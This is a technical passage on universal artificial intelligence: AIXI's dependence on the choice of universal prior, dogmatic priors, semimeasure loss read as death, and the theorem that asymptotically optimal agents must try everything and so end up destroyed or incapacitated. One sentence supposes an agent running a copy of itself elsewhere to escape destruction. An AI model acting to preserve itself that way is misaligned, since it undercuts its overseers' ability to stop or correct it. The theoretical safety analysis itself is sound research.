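An agent could instead ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this simple rule fails when every outcome falls below the threshold, as when a random number decides exactly how long someone will live. The rule also depends on how finely we describe outcomes, because ten happy years could count as one likely outcome or as many unlikely ones. Beckstead and Thomas propose a better version that ignores the extreme ends of the range of payoffs except to break ties. But either rule can lead an agent facing the lever to ignore a small chance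 of hell along with a small chance of heaven.

Some philosophers accept that a tiny probability of a vast payoff can be better than a sure good. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the argument with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the number of years by 10 if the chance of getting them is cut by 0.1 per cent, and each trade looks worth taking. After 50,000 trades, the ticket promises 10^50,000 years with a probability below 10^(−21), and its holder almost certainly dies that night. Anyone who denies that the final ticket is better than the first must refuse one of the trades, however much it offers, or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall.

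*Tiny probabilities of great value* gives further arguments for accepting the result and then questions their premises. One argument combines the principle that raising the chance of better outcomes improves a gamble with the principle that uncertainty about distant places we cannot affect should not influence our choices. In their general form, these principles contradict each other when applied to St Petersburg games, in which a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ units after n flips. Such a game has infinite expected value.

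The remaining reply is to put a ceiling on utility, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest solution. Beckstead and Thomas show that, for anyone who maximises expected value, a ceiling is exactly what prevents tiny chances of finite payoffs from outweighing every sure good. They also think it has serious ethical drawbacks. If much of the possible value already exists in remote galaxies, the total may be so close to the ceiling that ending extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing.

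This objection matters less for an artificial agent, because its designers can choose a reward scale without claiming that it measures everything of value. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and are discounted, every policy has a finite expected value. But a patient agent may still pull the lever for a one-in-a-million chance of heaven if it expects to lose only one step when the pull fails and gives too little weight to hell.

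## Which choices inside a universal prior decide whether the agent takes the risk?

A one-bit difference in program length can decide whether a patient agent gives up a safe button for an untried lever. Program length depends on the programming language, which the definition of a universal prior leaves open. Whoever specifies the agent must choose a language, and that choice determines how much prior weight the heaven and hell worlds get.

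### What a change of language costs

Theorists represent the language by a universal machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. The invariance theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) sets out, limits how much the choice of machine matters. For any two suitable machines U and V, there is a constant b such that, for every string x,

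|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ b,

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on U. A Lisp programmer can run any Python program by first writing a Python interpreter in Lisp. The shortest Lisp program for x is therefore never longer than the shortest Python program plus the interpreter.

Changing the universal machine has a limited effect on prediction. Suppose each of two machines can imitate the other with a 200-bit interpreter. Solomonoff induction makes at most about 1.4 mistakes per bit of the shortest program for the sequence, so switching machines raises that limit by at most about 280 mistakes, however long the sequence is. *Realism about the external world* (2026) expresses the same fact in terms of probabilities, stating that the priors from two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor on any sequence. Specialists therefore treat the choice of machine as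 largely insignificant.

The constant can still be enormous. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for any particular sequence, there are two machines whose probabilities differ by an arbitrarily large factor. A 200-bit interpreter allows a hypothesis's weight to differ by a factor of up to 2^200 between machines. A predictor can overcome a large constant because it keeps making predictions forever, but an agent may get only one chance to decide about a trap.

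Hutter had already observed that no active agent can have error bounds like those for prediction. Leike and Hutter then constructed universal priors that make AIXI behave absurdly, which showed that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

### The dogmatic prior

Their main construction combines an ordinary universal mixture ξ with a look-alike ν, which copies ξ until the agent first departs from a chosen computable policy π and then sends it to hell. The new mixture is

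ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior dogmatic, because the fear of hell makes the agent conform to π, whatever π is. The prior is still universal. ξ gives positive weight to every hypothesis in the class, so ξ′ does too, and the weights add up to less than 1, as the definition allows.

Let ε be 0.1 and let π be the policy of pressing the button at every step. The two parts of the mixture then have weights of 0.5 and 0.05, a ratio of 10 to 1. As with any look-alike, pressing the button does not change that ratio. The agent still learns about the button, because weight within ξ moves to the hypotheses that predict the button's rewards correctly, and ν copies the improved predictions.

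Continuing to press has the same value in both parts, which approaches 0.6 if the button always pays 0.6. Pulling the lever has a value of 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ. Its value in the new mixture is therefore at most

[1/(1 + ε)] × 0 + [ε/(1 + ε)] × 1 = ε/(1 + ε) = 1/11 ≈ 0.09.

The agent keeps pressing the button even if ξ on its own assigns a probability near 1 to the lever leading to heaven. In general, as long as the agent has followed π so far and the value of π under ξ is above ε, the next action of π is the only optimal one. The agent can deviate only when that value becomes very low. If the button stopped giving reward, the estimated value of pressing it could fall below 1/11, and the agent might then pull the lever because it would have little expected reward to lose.

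A prior that is dogmatic about a policy π can also make AIXI bad at predicting bits, a task that Solomonoff induction does well. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π predicts exactly one bit in three correctly. AIXI then keeps following π and averages a reward of 1/3, although random guessing would average 1/2.

Leike and Hutter note that dogmatic priors affect Bayesian agents in general, as long as the designer may reweight the hypotheses freely. One exception is the class of all ergodic MDPs, where the Bayes-optimal agent approaches the best possible value if its effective horizon grows without limit. This class excludes any world that punishes one deviation with eternal hell, because such a world is not ergodic.

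A second construction, the indifference prior, makes every policy equally good for an agent that ignores reward after some step m. Suppose the agent has two actions. The universal machine that defines the prior reads the first m bits of each program as a list of switches, and a 1 in position t swaps the two actions at step t. Every list has the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the world is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions. All policies then have the same value, and the agent's behaviour depends on how its designer breaks ties. The machine is contrived, since all its programs are longer than m bits, and it works only for the lifetime m it was built for.

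### The same worlds, opposite behaviour

Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to show that AIXI can imitate any computable policy π. Their corollary is that for any ε above zero, some universal prior gives AIXI a value within ε of π's value in every world, measured from the first step. The proof relies on discounting. If each step counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, the rewards after step 230 carry less than a tenth of the total weight, so for ε = 0.1 the agent needs to follow π only until then. There are finitely many histories of that length, and π has a value above zero under ξ in all of them. A dogmatic prior built with a number smaller than all those values therefore keeps the agent on π for all 230 steps.

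Suppose the lever really does lead to hell. Always pressing the button then has a value of 0.6, and pulling the lever at once has a value of 0. By the corollary, AIXI has a value above 0.5 under one universal prior and below 0.1 under another. The agent with the second prior pulls the lever on its first step. The first prior can be chosen so that the agent never pulls it. This is possible because the ordinary mixture's estimate of the button's value stays above zero and tends to 0.6, so some positive ε is below every estimate the agent will ever make.

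Leike and Hutter state the corollary in terms of value and do not discuss experiments, so applying it to experiments is an inference from their result. Both priors cover every computable world, so breadth alone does not determine whether the agent runs the experiment.

The standard measures of optimality do not favour either agent. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI's optimality underlies a formal measure of machine intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's reward averaged over all computable worlds under a universal prior. AIXI has the highest score under its own prior, but one with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another prior. Under at least one universal prior, doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

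A different criterion, Pareto optimality, requires only that no other policy do at least as well in every world and better in at least one. AIXI satisfies it, but Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy does too. For any two policies, the class contains a world that, once their actions differ, rewards the first forever and punishes the second forever. Pulling the lever at once and never pulling it are therefore both Pareto optimal.

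### No prior makes AIXI test everything

Laurent Orseau showed that no choice of prior weights leads AIXI to try every promising action eventually. In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable worlds, because it eventually stops exploring. Orseau traces the difficulty to the fact that AIXI acts, whereas Solomonoff induction only predicts.

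An agent that stops experimenting can miss heaven. Suppose that in some world the agent never pulls the lever after step 1,000. The class also contains a world that is identical except that any pull after step 1,000 leads to heaven. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it never pulls the lever after step 1,000 in the second world either. The dogmatic prior needed contrived weights, but Orseau's result holds for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class.

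Leike and Hutter attribute the prior's lasting influence to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more must start exploiting what it knows before it has learned much, so it relies heavily on its prior and explores too little to correct the prior's biases. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds bursts of exploration and, on average over time, approaches the optimal value whichever universal machine its designer chooses. But it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues later proved that exploring this thoroughly is ruinous for the agent.

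### The search for a natural machine

The bad priors use strange machines, so a natural machine might avoid the problem. Markus Müller looked for one in 2010 by imagining machines that simulate one another at random, with short interpreters more likely than long ones. He found that this process has no stable long-run distribution over the machines, which would have provided a neutral way to weight them.

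One could also accept only machines that have short interpreters to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter calculated how long the interpreters would be for their bad priors. The dogmatic machine can run the standard machine's programs using log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is only 4 bits for ε = 0.1. In the other direction, the interpreter must describe the standard machine, π and ε. That takes few extra bits if π is as simple as "always press the button", so a limit on interpreter length would mainly exclude complicated dogmas. It would be more effective against the indifference prior, which requires m bits for a lifetime of m steps. Leike and Hutter object that the test itself requires a standard machine, so it only replaces one choice of machine with another.

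*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one reference machine as a Schelling point, an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. They could still write programs in their preferred languages and translate them. Such an agreement would keep the constants small in theorems about learning from data, but it would not show that an agent using the agreed machine assigns sensible odds to heaven and hell.

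*Realism about the external world* avoids choosing a universal machine by accepting only predictions that hold for every such machine. By that standard, a universal prior does not predict whether AIXI pulls the lever.

Sterkenburg doubts that program length deserves its special status. Universal machines and computable sets of weights generate the same priors, so measuring simplicity on a machine is no less subjective than choosing the weights directly. The proof that a universal prior predicts well requires only that every hypothesis gets some weight, not that simpler hypotheses get more. That requirement doesn't determine whether an agent takes the risk, because both the agent that pulls the lever at once and the one that never pulls it satisfy it.

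### Changing the prior or forcing exploration

In an online discussion of Leike and Hutter's result, one participant proposed a learning phase as a remedy. Human operators would override the agent's controls and make it try many different actions, and the hypothesis that predicted hell would lose its weight when hell failed to appear. Another participant asked how the operators would know when the agent had explored enough. A prior might give a large weight to a world exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if the sun blows up, and no ordinary training period could refute that hypothesis.

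Forced exploration also has a drawback that the discussion mentioned only briefly. It corrects a dogmatic prior by making the agent take the actions that the prior predicts will end badly. If one of those actions really is a trap, the operators will have forced the agent into it.

A related proposal was to find the lowest exploration rate that works acceptably for most priors, which might be easier than checking that a prior leads to sensible exploration on its own. The reply gave the example of two physical theories that fit every observation so far. An experiment could distinguish them, but it would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, but a fixed exploration rate does not vary with that probability. On this view, a Bayes-optimal agent with a good prior already explores the right amount, and the unsolved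 problem is to say what makes a prior good.

Several participants expected an ordinary language such as C++ to cause no trouble, since making hell so probable takes deliberate design, but nobody had a proof. One participant pointed out that another of Leike and Hutter's corollaries limits what such a proof could achieve. Whatever machine AIXI uses, there is a universal mixture of worlds in which its first action almost certainly leads to hell and every other first action almost certainly leads to heaven. AIXI scores at most ε on that mixture, while any policy that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε. So a natural language might prevent absurd fears, but it would not protect an agent from a world designed to make its first action disastrous.

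### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Even after choosing a machine, a designer has to decide how to treat programs that stop producing observations. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, because that would solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program ever finishes. A universal mixture therefore includes them. Suppose a hypothesis gives a total probability of 0.7 to all possible next observations and 0.3 to its program outputting nothing more. Mathematicians call such a hypothesis a semimeasure and the missing 0.3 its semimeasure loss. The value of an action then depends on the value the designer assigns to the missing probability.

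Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret semimeasure loss, the amount by which the probabilities of the agent's next observation sum to less than 1, as the probability that the agent dies. An agent that receives no further observation can take no further action. They prove that, for an agent that maximises value, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. When rewards range from 0 to 1, this is the worst possible outcome.

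Because death is worth 0, the agent's behaviour depends on the sign of its rewards. Normally, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because it lowers the value of every policy equally. But suppose the button gives a reward of 0.6 and the agent knows that pulling the lever ends its interaction with the world. The agent presses the button, since 0.6 is more than 0. After the subtraction, the button gives −0.4 but death is still worth 0, so the agent pulls the lever. Martin and colleagues prove in general that an agent that knows its world avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and seeks it if they are negative. They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safeguard by leading a dangerously capable agent to destroy itself, but warn that a suicidal agent would also be a hazard.

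Martin and colleagues show that AIXI, which does not know which world it is in, becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives. Suppose one world carries a 1 per cent risk of death at every step and another is safe but otherwise identical. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky world relative to the safe one by 0.99. After 1,000 steps, those odds have fallen by a factor of about 23,000, even if the risk is real. Only death would be evidence for the risky world, and a dead agent cannot learn from it. An agent that survives a series of dangerous experiments therefore grows surer that they were safe.

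This effect disappears if the only danger is a cliff and the agent never jumps, because the cliff is then like the untried lever. AIXI can become certain that it will live forever on its present course and still believe that jumping would kill it.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. On this reading, the hypothesis's predictions about what happens next are incomplete, and the agent considers every way of completing them. Wyeth and Hutter calculate value with a Choquet integral, which here assumes the worst completion. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, that completion gives 0 forever, so the value is the same as on the death reading.

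The two readings come apart in what they call a "perilous" world. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

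so action 1 is the better choice.

But a reward of 0 is impossible in this world, so the worst completion gives 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter note only that this raises the value of action 2 above 2/3. The full sum is 4/3, which makes always taking action 2 better than always taking action 1. A third method, Solomonoff's normalisation, ignores programs that have stopped and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. This removes the danger entirely and gives action 2 a value of 2.

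Under the ignorance reading, the agent's choice also doesn't depend on the sign of rewards. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the worst possible reward falls from 0 to −1, so the agent with the button and the lever still presses the button.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program tends to stop producing output where an agent would die, but they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. Sterkenburg has a different objection to interpreting missing probability as an ending. If a sequence of bits can represent anything a predictor might face, it could also represent the end of the world, so missing probability isn't needed for that. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* treats the question as a design choice. It sets missing rewards to 0 for simplicity, but also describes a version in which the agent counts them as a large loss,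 so that a hypothesis that stops producing output has the same effect as one that predicts hell.

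## Why does guaranteed eventual success in every possible world require trying everything?

An agent with a dogmatic prior may press its button forever, even if the lever would have led to heaven. To prevent this, a designer could require asymptotic optimality, the formal condition that the agent eventually acts as well as it can in every world of the class, whatever its prior. But when the class contains all computable worlds, an agent can meet this condition only by testing everything it can do, including actions that look ruinous.

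### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of the standard. Let V*(t) be the highest value that any policy could attain in the true world from the agent's position at step t, and let V(t) be the value of the agent's own policy from the same position. The gap between them is

d(t) = V*(t) − V(t).

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if d(t) tends to 0 in every world of the class. Where chance is involved, this must happen with probability 1. An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap tends to 0:

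[d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)] / n → 0.

Under the weak standard, an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks toward zero. An agent that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes only 20 mistakes in its first million steps.

Both standards measure V*(t) from the agent's current situation, so an agent that ruined itself on its first step counts as optimal from its second step onward. Lattimore and Hutter considered this an unavoidable consequence of learning in worlds where mistakes can be permanent. Leike and Hutter add that an agent could even satisfy the weak standard by steering into traps, because the best policy inside a trap may be very simple.

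Asymptotic optimality therefore demands much less than low regret, which requires an agent to do as well as it could have done from the beginning. Leike connects the two standards, but only for worlds where the agent can recover from its mistakes. Theorists already knew that algorithms designed for low regret in ergodic worlds fall into traps when traps exist. Cohen and colleagues consider their theorem more substantial because it shows that even the weaker standard leads to ruin.

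### Why the agent must pull the lever

Suppose the button always gives a reward of 0.6, the lever leads to hell, and an agent never pulls the lever. Then it never pulls the lever in μ_heaven either, because the two worlds are identical until the first pull. A single pull there would have raised its value from 0.6 to 1, so the agent stays 0.4 below the optimal value and fails the standard.

An agent that meets the standard in every computable world must therefore pull the lever at some point, both in μ_heaven and in the true world. In the true world, pulling the lever sends the agent to hell, where the gap is 0.

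Asymptotic optimality requires the agent to succeed in μ_heaven even if it considers that world almost impossible. An agent that maximises expected reward would instead weigh a one-in-a-million chance of heaven against the value of the button.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version, which they call the "Try Everything" lemma. A behaviour here is any deterministic policy that a program can compute, and a context is any set of histories that a program can recognise, such as those in which the lamp has just shown red. If a context keeps recurring, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out any given behaviour from that context infinitely many times, for any fixed number of consecutive steps.

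Suppose that in the true world each pull of the lever only wastes one step, and that the agent pulls it after a red light exactly 1,000 times and then never again. Another world gives every observation and reward the same probability as the true one until the 1,001st such pull, and maximal reward forever from then on. This world is computable, because a program can count the pulls. In it, whenever the lamp shows red after the first 1,000 pulls, the agent could get maximal reward forever by pulling the lever again. Because it never does, it gets only what it would get in the true world, and its value at those moments is 0.6 or less. Red lights keep coming, so the gap between the best achievable value and the agent's own keeps returning to at least 0.4, and the agent fails the standard.

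Randomising doesn't help. If the agent stops pulling for good, its chance of ever pulling again must tend to 0, and that chance of reaching heaven by accident is too small to close the gap. The probability that the agent stops after exactly 1,000 pulls is therefore 0. The same argument applies to every other number of pulls, and these probabilities add up to 0, so the probability that the agent ever stops is 0.

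The proof extends to behaviours of any length by adding one step at a time. Once we know that the agent takes the first step of a behaviour infinitely often, we can consider a world where heaven follows the 1,001st time the agent completes the first two steps. An agent that kept stopping after the first step would repeatedly miss the chance to reach heaven in that world. With only a button and a lever, there are 1,048,576 sequences of 20 actions, and the agent performs each of them infinitely often.

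An asymptotically optimal agent can never stop exploring, however often it fails. After a million failed pulls, the class still contains a world in which the next pull leads to heaven. A Bayes-optimal agent can give up after a single failure, but an asymptotically optimal agent must keep searching even in hell, because in some world that matches everything it has observed, one more sequence of actions leads out.

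Lattimore and Hutter had used the same kind of look-alike to prove that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discounting. In their example, the action "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down" choices, since each run would lower its value. But in a look-alike world, a long enough run of "down" leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes a run that long, so it never discovers the reward, and its value in that world stays at least 1/4 below the optimum.

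An agent that randomises can avoid this conflict. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the probability tends to 0, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the exploration never ends. Such an agent explores about 14 times in its first million steps and about 7 more times by step one billion. This schedule is too simple for the class of all computable worlds. However, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) built a randomised agent that meets the strong standard in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, provided the agent does not become ever more far-sighted.

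### From trying everything to destruction

Each attempt at a dangerous behaviour may be fairly safe. Suppose that every attempt destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, whatever happened on earlier attempts. The chance of surviving n attempts is then at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 per cent, the agent's chance of survival is 37 per cent after 100 attempts, about 0.7 per cent after 500 and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. An agent that repeats the behaviour forever survives with probability 0.

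This calculation and the lemma together give the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the true world satisfies the No Heaven condition (explained below), then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible.

Applied to the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent ends up either destroyed or what the paper calls "incapacitated", meaning it can no longer bring about its own destruction. According to the paper, this would be no loss for a chess program but a severe one for an advanced agent acting in the real world. For example, an autopilot that could not crash its aircraft under any circumstances would have little control over it.

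The theorem does not depend on how destruction is defined. It could mean that the agent receives zero reward forever, or that its actions no longer affect what it observes. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave the definition open because every simple one has awkward cases. For example, if an agent arranges for a copy of itself to run on another machine before the original stops receiving rewards, it may not have been destroyed.

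Since the theorem covers every event, it also applies to harm the agent might do to others and to good things it might achieve. Inaccessibility has to be one of the two outcomes because some events rule out others, as when the agent shatters a vase and can no longer sell the vase intact.

### What "inaccessible" and "No Heaven" mean

An event is accessible infinitely often if there is a computable behaviour and a recognisable, recurring context such that, whenever the agent carries out the behaviour for k steps from that context, the event follows with a probability greater than ε. The number of steps k and the probability ε > 0 must stay fixed across recurrences. Otherwise, the event counts as having become inaccessible.

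For a lever that is always within reach and leads to hell, one pull is enough, so the agent is certain to end up there. But an event can count as inaccessible while remaining possible. Suppose the first attempt at some behaviour destroys the agent with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with probability 1/16 and so on. The chance of surviving them all is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

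Every attempt carries some risk, but the risks eventually fall below any fixed ε. If the agent has no option more dangerous than these attempts, the theorem allows it to keep making them forever and survive. Calling the agent "incapacitated" would then be misleading, because it may have lost no abilities and engineers might just have made its surroundings safer after each attempt.

The definition also excludes dangers that arise only a limited number of times and dangers that no program could recognise when they arise. An agent with only one chance to enter a trap can decline it without contradicting the theorem.

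The No Heaven condition requires that the agent's value in the true world does not approach 1. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't come to receive nearly maximal reward for almost all of its effective horizon. The proof needs this condition because a look-alike must offer more reward than the agent already gets. If every press of the button gave a reward of 1, μ_heaven would offer no improvement and the agent could keep pressing it forever. If each press gave 0.99, the agent would have to try the lever, since a permanent gap of 0.01 still violates the standard.

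Designers could try to use this exception by promising an agent nearly maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that recognised the promise could stop exploring, but that this would basically freeze its policy. The asymptotically optimal agents known when they wrote explore thoroughly even in such a world, so the conclusion applies to those agents even without the condition.

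An agent may still have to explore under a looser standard. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) requires only that the gap eventually stays within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, an agent that gets a reward of 0.6 from the button must still try the lever, because its gap in μ_heaven is 0.4. It could leave the lever alone only if the button gave at least 0.9.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which requires the dangerous context to occur regularly, meaning that its share of all steps does not shrink to 0. Suppose the lever works only when the lamp is red. If the lamp is red on one step in ten, an agent that ignores a possible heaven has an average gap of at least 0.04, which violates the weak standard. If the lamp is red only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, an agent with a fixed discount factor can ignore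 the lever, because the effect of the missed opportunities on the average shrinks to 0. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent may therefore survive if the opportunities for destruction become rare enough.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem sets no time by which the agent must be destroyed, and asymptotic optimality has no deadline either. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) think specific rates of convergence are probably impossible for such large classes of environments. They study a version of the standard in which the probability that the agent falls short of optimal by more than any given amount tends to 0, but at an unknown rate.

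A designer can therefore fix the agent's behaviour for any finite period without affecting whether it meets the standard. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 presses the button for 1,000 steps before it starts exploring. At the outset, everything after those steps carries about 0.004 per cent of the total weight, so the agent's value is almost the same as that of an agent that never pulls the lever, even though the first agent is certain to pull it eventually.

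In practice the pull could come much sooner. Kim and Lee's agent takes a random action at a fixed rate forever. With the same discount factor, their theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only if that rate is no more than one step in 10,000. At that rate, with two actions available, random exploration alone would make the agent pull the lever about once every 20,000 steps.

The theorem also does not cover agents that maximise an average over possible worlds. One of its authors recalls suspecting as a child that he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something enormously valuable. A Bayes-optimal agent can leave such a question unsettled indefinitely, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent has to jump to find out.

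An ordinary program without a source of randomness cannot satisfy the theorem's premise either, because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic policy meets even the weak standard. For any such policy, there is a computable world that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from the policy and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets no reward in that world, although a reward of 1 was available at every step. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that this matters much in practice, since the world is about as complex as the policy and seems unlikely unless something is working against the agent. However, a program that explores nearly as thoroughly as the standard requires could still destroy itself.

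In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, a reader questioned whether the result applies to real life. The reader argued that the agent has to allow for universes in which the laws of physics change tomorrow, but people know this won't happen, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only pretty sure of it, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force them to either give up knowledge, and perhaps good policies too, or destroy themselves. Slowing down science in certain dangerous areas would be one way to choose safety.

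The result depends on the class of worlds, because the proof fails if the class contains no look-alikes in which one more attempt leads to heaven. Removing these look-alikes means treating them as impossible. Giving them a very low probability is not enough, because asymptotic optimality requires eventual success in every world in the class, however improbable.

### Bayes-optimality as an alternative

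Cohen and colleagues think a Bayes-optimal agent can reasonably stop exploring, but they conclude that artificial agents may need something like parenting. Another reader asked why they did not recommend Bayes-optimality instead of asymptotic optimality.

Cohen answered that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior, so we can say little in general about how much a Bayes-optimal agent will explore or learn. Such an agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety less badly than an asymptotically optimal one, but it isn't guaranteed to strike the right balance. The simplest version of parenting would involve a Bayes-optimal agent whose "parents" would guide it towards situations where the trade-off is less severe.

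The claim about priors follows from Leike and Hutter's work on dogmatic priors. For an agent with a finite lifetime, their result is exact and covers every policy, computable or not. Never pulling the lever is therefore Bayes-optimal under some prior, but an asymptotically optimal agent cannot follow that policy unless its rewards are already close to the maximum.

The two standards are closer in the long run than this contrast suggests. Kim and Lee prove that if a policy meets their version of the strong standard in every world of a class, it eventually comes within the same tolerance of Bayes-optimality, whatever positive weights the prior gives those worlds. This holds even for a cautious prior under which a Bayes-optimal agent would never have pulled the lever, because their result also compares the agent only with what it can still expect from its current position. By then, it has already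 pulled the lever and learned what it does. The reverse does not hold, because AIXI is Bayes-optimal from the start but is not asymptotically optimal.

Lattimore and Hutter suggested in 2011 that even the weak standard might be too strong, and that theorists should look for a weaker one that was still useful. When Leike and Hutter reviewed the proposals in 2015, weak asymptotic optimality was the only one they found that was nontrivial, independent of the choice of universal machine, and attainable in the class of all computable worlds, but they also doubted that it was a good standard.

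A participant in the online discussion asked how to weaken the guarantee without falling back on maximising expected reward. Requiring good results across a range of worlds, weighted by what the designer knows, leads back to maximising expected reward. The participant suggested comparing the agent only with the best algorithm in a limited set, chosen to exclude algorithms that simply pick the best action. But obvious candidates, such as all algorithms that run in polynomial time, include some that pick the best action by luck. The only alternative Cohen could offer was the guarantee proved later in the paper, that an agent will eventually do at least as well as a mentor.

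## How do Thompson sampling, optimism and curiosity treat a suspected trap?

Researchers build agents with several exploration rules that fall between maximising expected reward and trying everything. To compare them, suppose that the button gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The agent assigns a probability of 1 per cent to the lever leading to heaven and 99 per cent to it leading to hell. Pulling the lever has an expected value of 0.01, so a Bayes-optimal agent never pulls it. Most of these exploration rules eventually lead the agent to pull it, and one does so on the first step.

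### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for problems like choosing among slot machines. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights and acts as if it were true. In the version Leike and colleagues study, the agent follows the best policy for that hypothesis for one effective horizon, then draws again.

In the example, the agent presses the button whenever it draws hell and pulls the lever when it draws heaven. Pressing the button leaves the weights unchanged, so the chance of drawing heaven is 1 per cent in every period until the agent pulls. The probability that it has pulled the lever within n periods is

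1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63 per cent after 100 periods and 95 per cent after 300. When the agent does pull, the lever is still 99 per cent likely to lead to hell. After 300 periods, the agent is therefore in hell with a probability of about 94 per cent and in heaven with a probability of about 1 per cent.

A lower weight on heaven only delays the pull. With a weight of one in a million, the agent pulls after a million periods on average, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent never does.

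A Bayes-optimal agent treats ignorance and chance alike, but Thompson sampling does not. Suppose a Thompson sampling agent has a single hypothesis, which gives the lever a 1 per cent chance of leading to heaven and a 99 per cent chance of leading to hell. The agent always draws that hypothesis, calculates that the lever is worth 0.01, and never pulls it. Its predictions are the same as before, but they now come from one hypothesis instead of two.

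The class of all lower semicomputable worlds contains the agent's own mixture ξ, so a prior can give ξ almost all the weight. Leike and colleagues use this to show that Thompson sampling can come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour. If ξ has 99.9 per cent of the weight in the example, the agent draws the separate heaven hypothesis only once in 100,000 periods.

They also show that Thompson sampling can do much worse than a Bayes-optimal agent, even without traps. Suppose there are 101 buttons. One always gives a reward of 0.995, one of the other 100 gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Bayes-optimal agent keeps pressing the 0.995 button and loses 0.5 reward over 100 steps compared with always pressing the best button. Thompson sampling searches for the best button and loses about 50.

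The persistence that makes Thompson sampling dangerous also lets it correct an unfounded fear. Suppose a dogmatic prior gives 10/11 of the weight to a hypothesis on which the lever leads to hell, and 1/11 to hypotheses on which it is better than the button. The agent has a 95 per cent chance of pulling the lever within 32 periods, whether or not the fear is justified. Pulling it ruins the agent if the lever does lead to hell, and otherwise reveals a better action.

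### Optimism

An optimistic agent plans for the best case among the hypotheses it has not ruled out. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) starts with a finite class of deterministic worlds. The agent picks the hypothesis with the highest achievable value and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. When an observation contradicts the hypothesis, the agent discards it and repeats the process with those that remain.

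The lever would yield 1 in heaven and the button yields only 0.5, so this agent pulls the lever on its first step. It ignores the 1 per cent probability and would do the same if the probability were one in a trillion.

This agent provably acts optimally eventually. Its class of hypotheses is finite, so observations can contradict only finitely many of them, and at some point the agent settles on one that nothing it observes will ever contradict. From then on it receives exactly the reward that hypothesis predicts. This is at least as much as the best policy could earn in the true world, because the true world is also among the remaining hypotheses and none of them predicts a higher reward.

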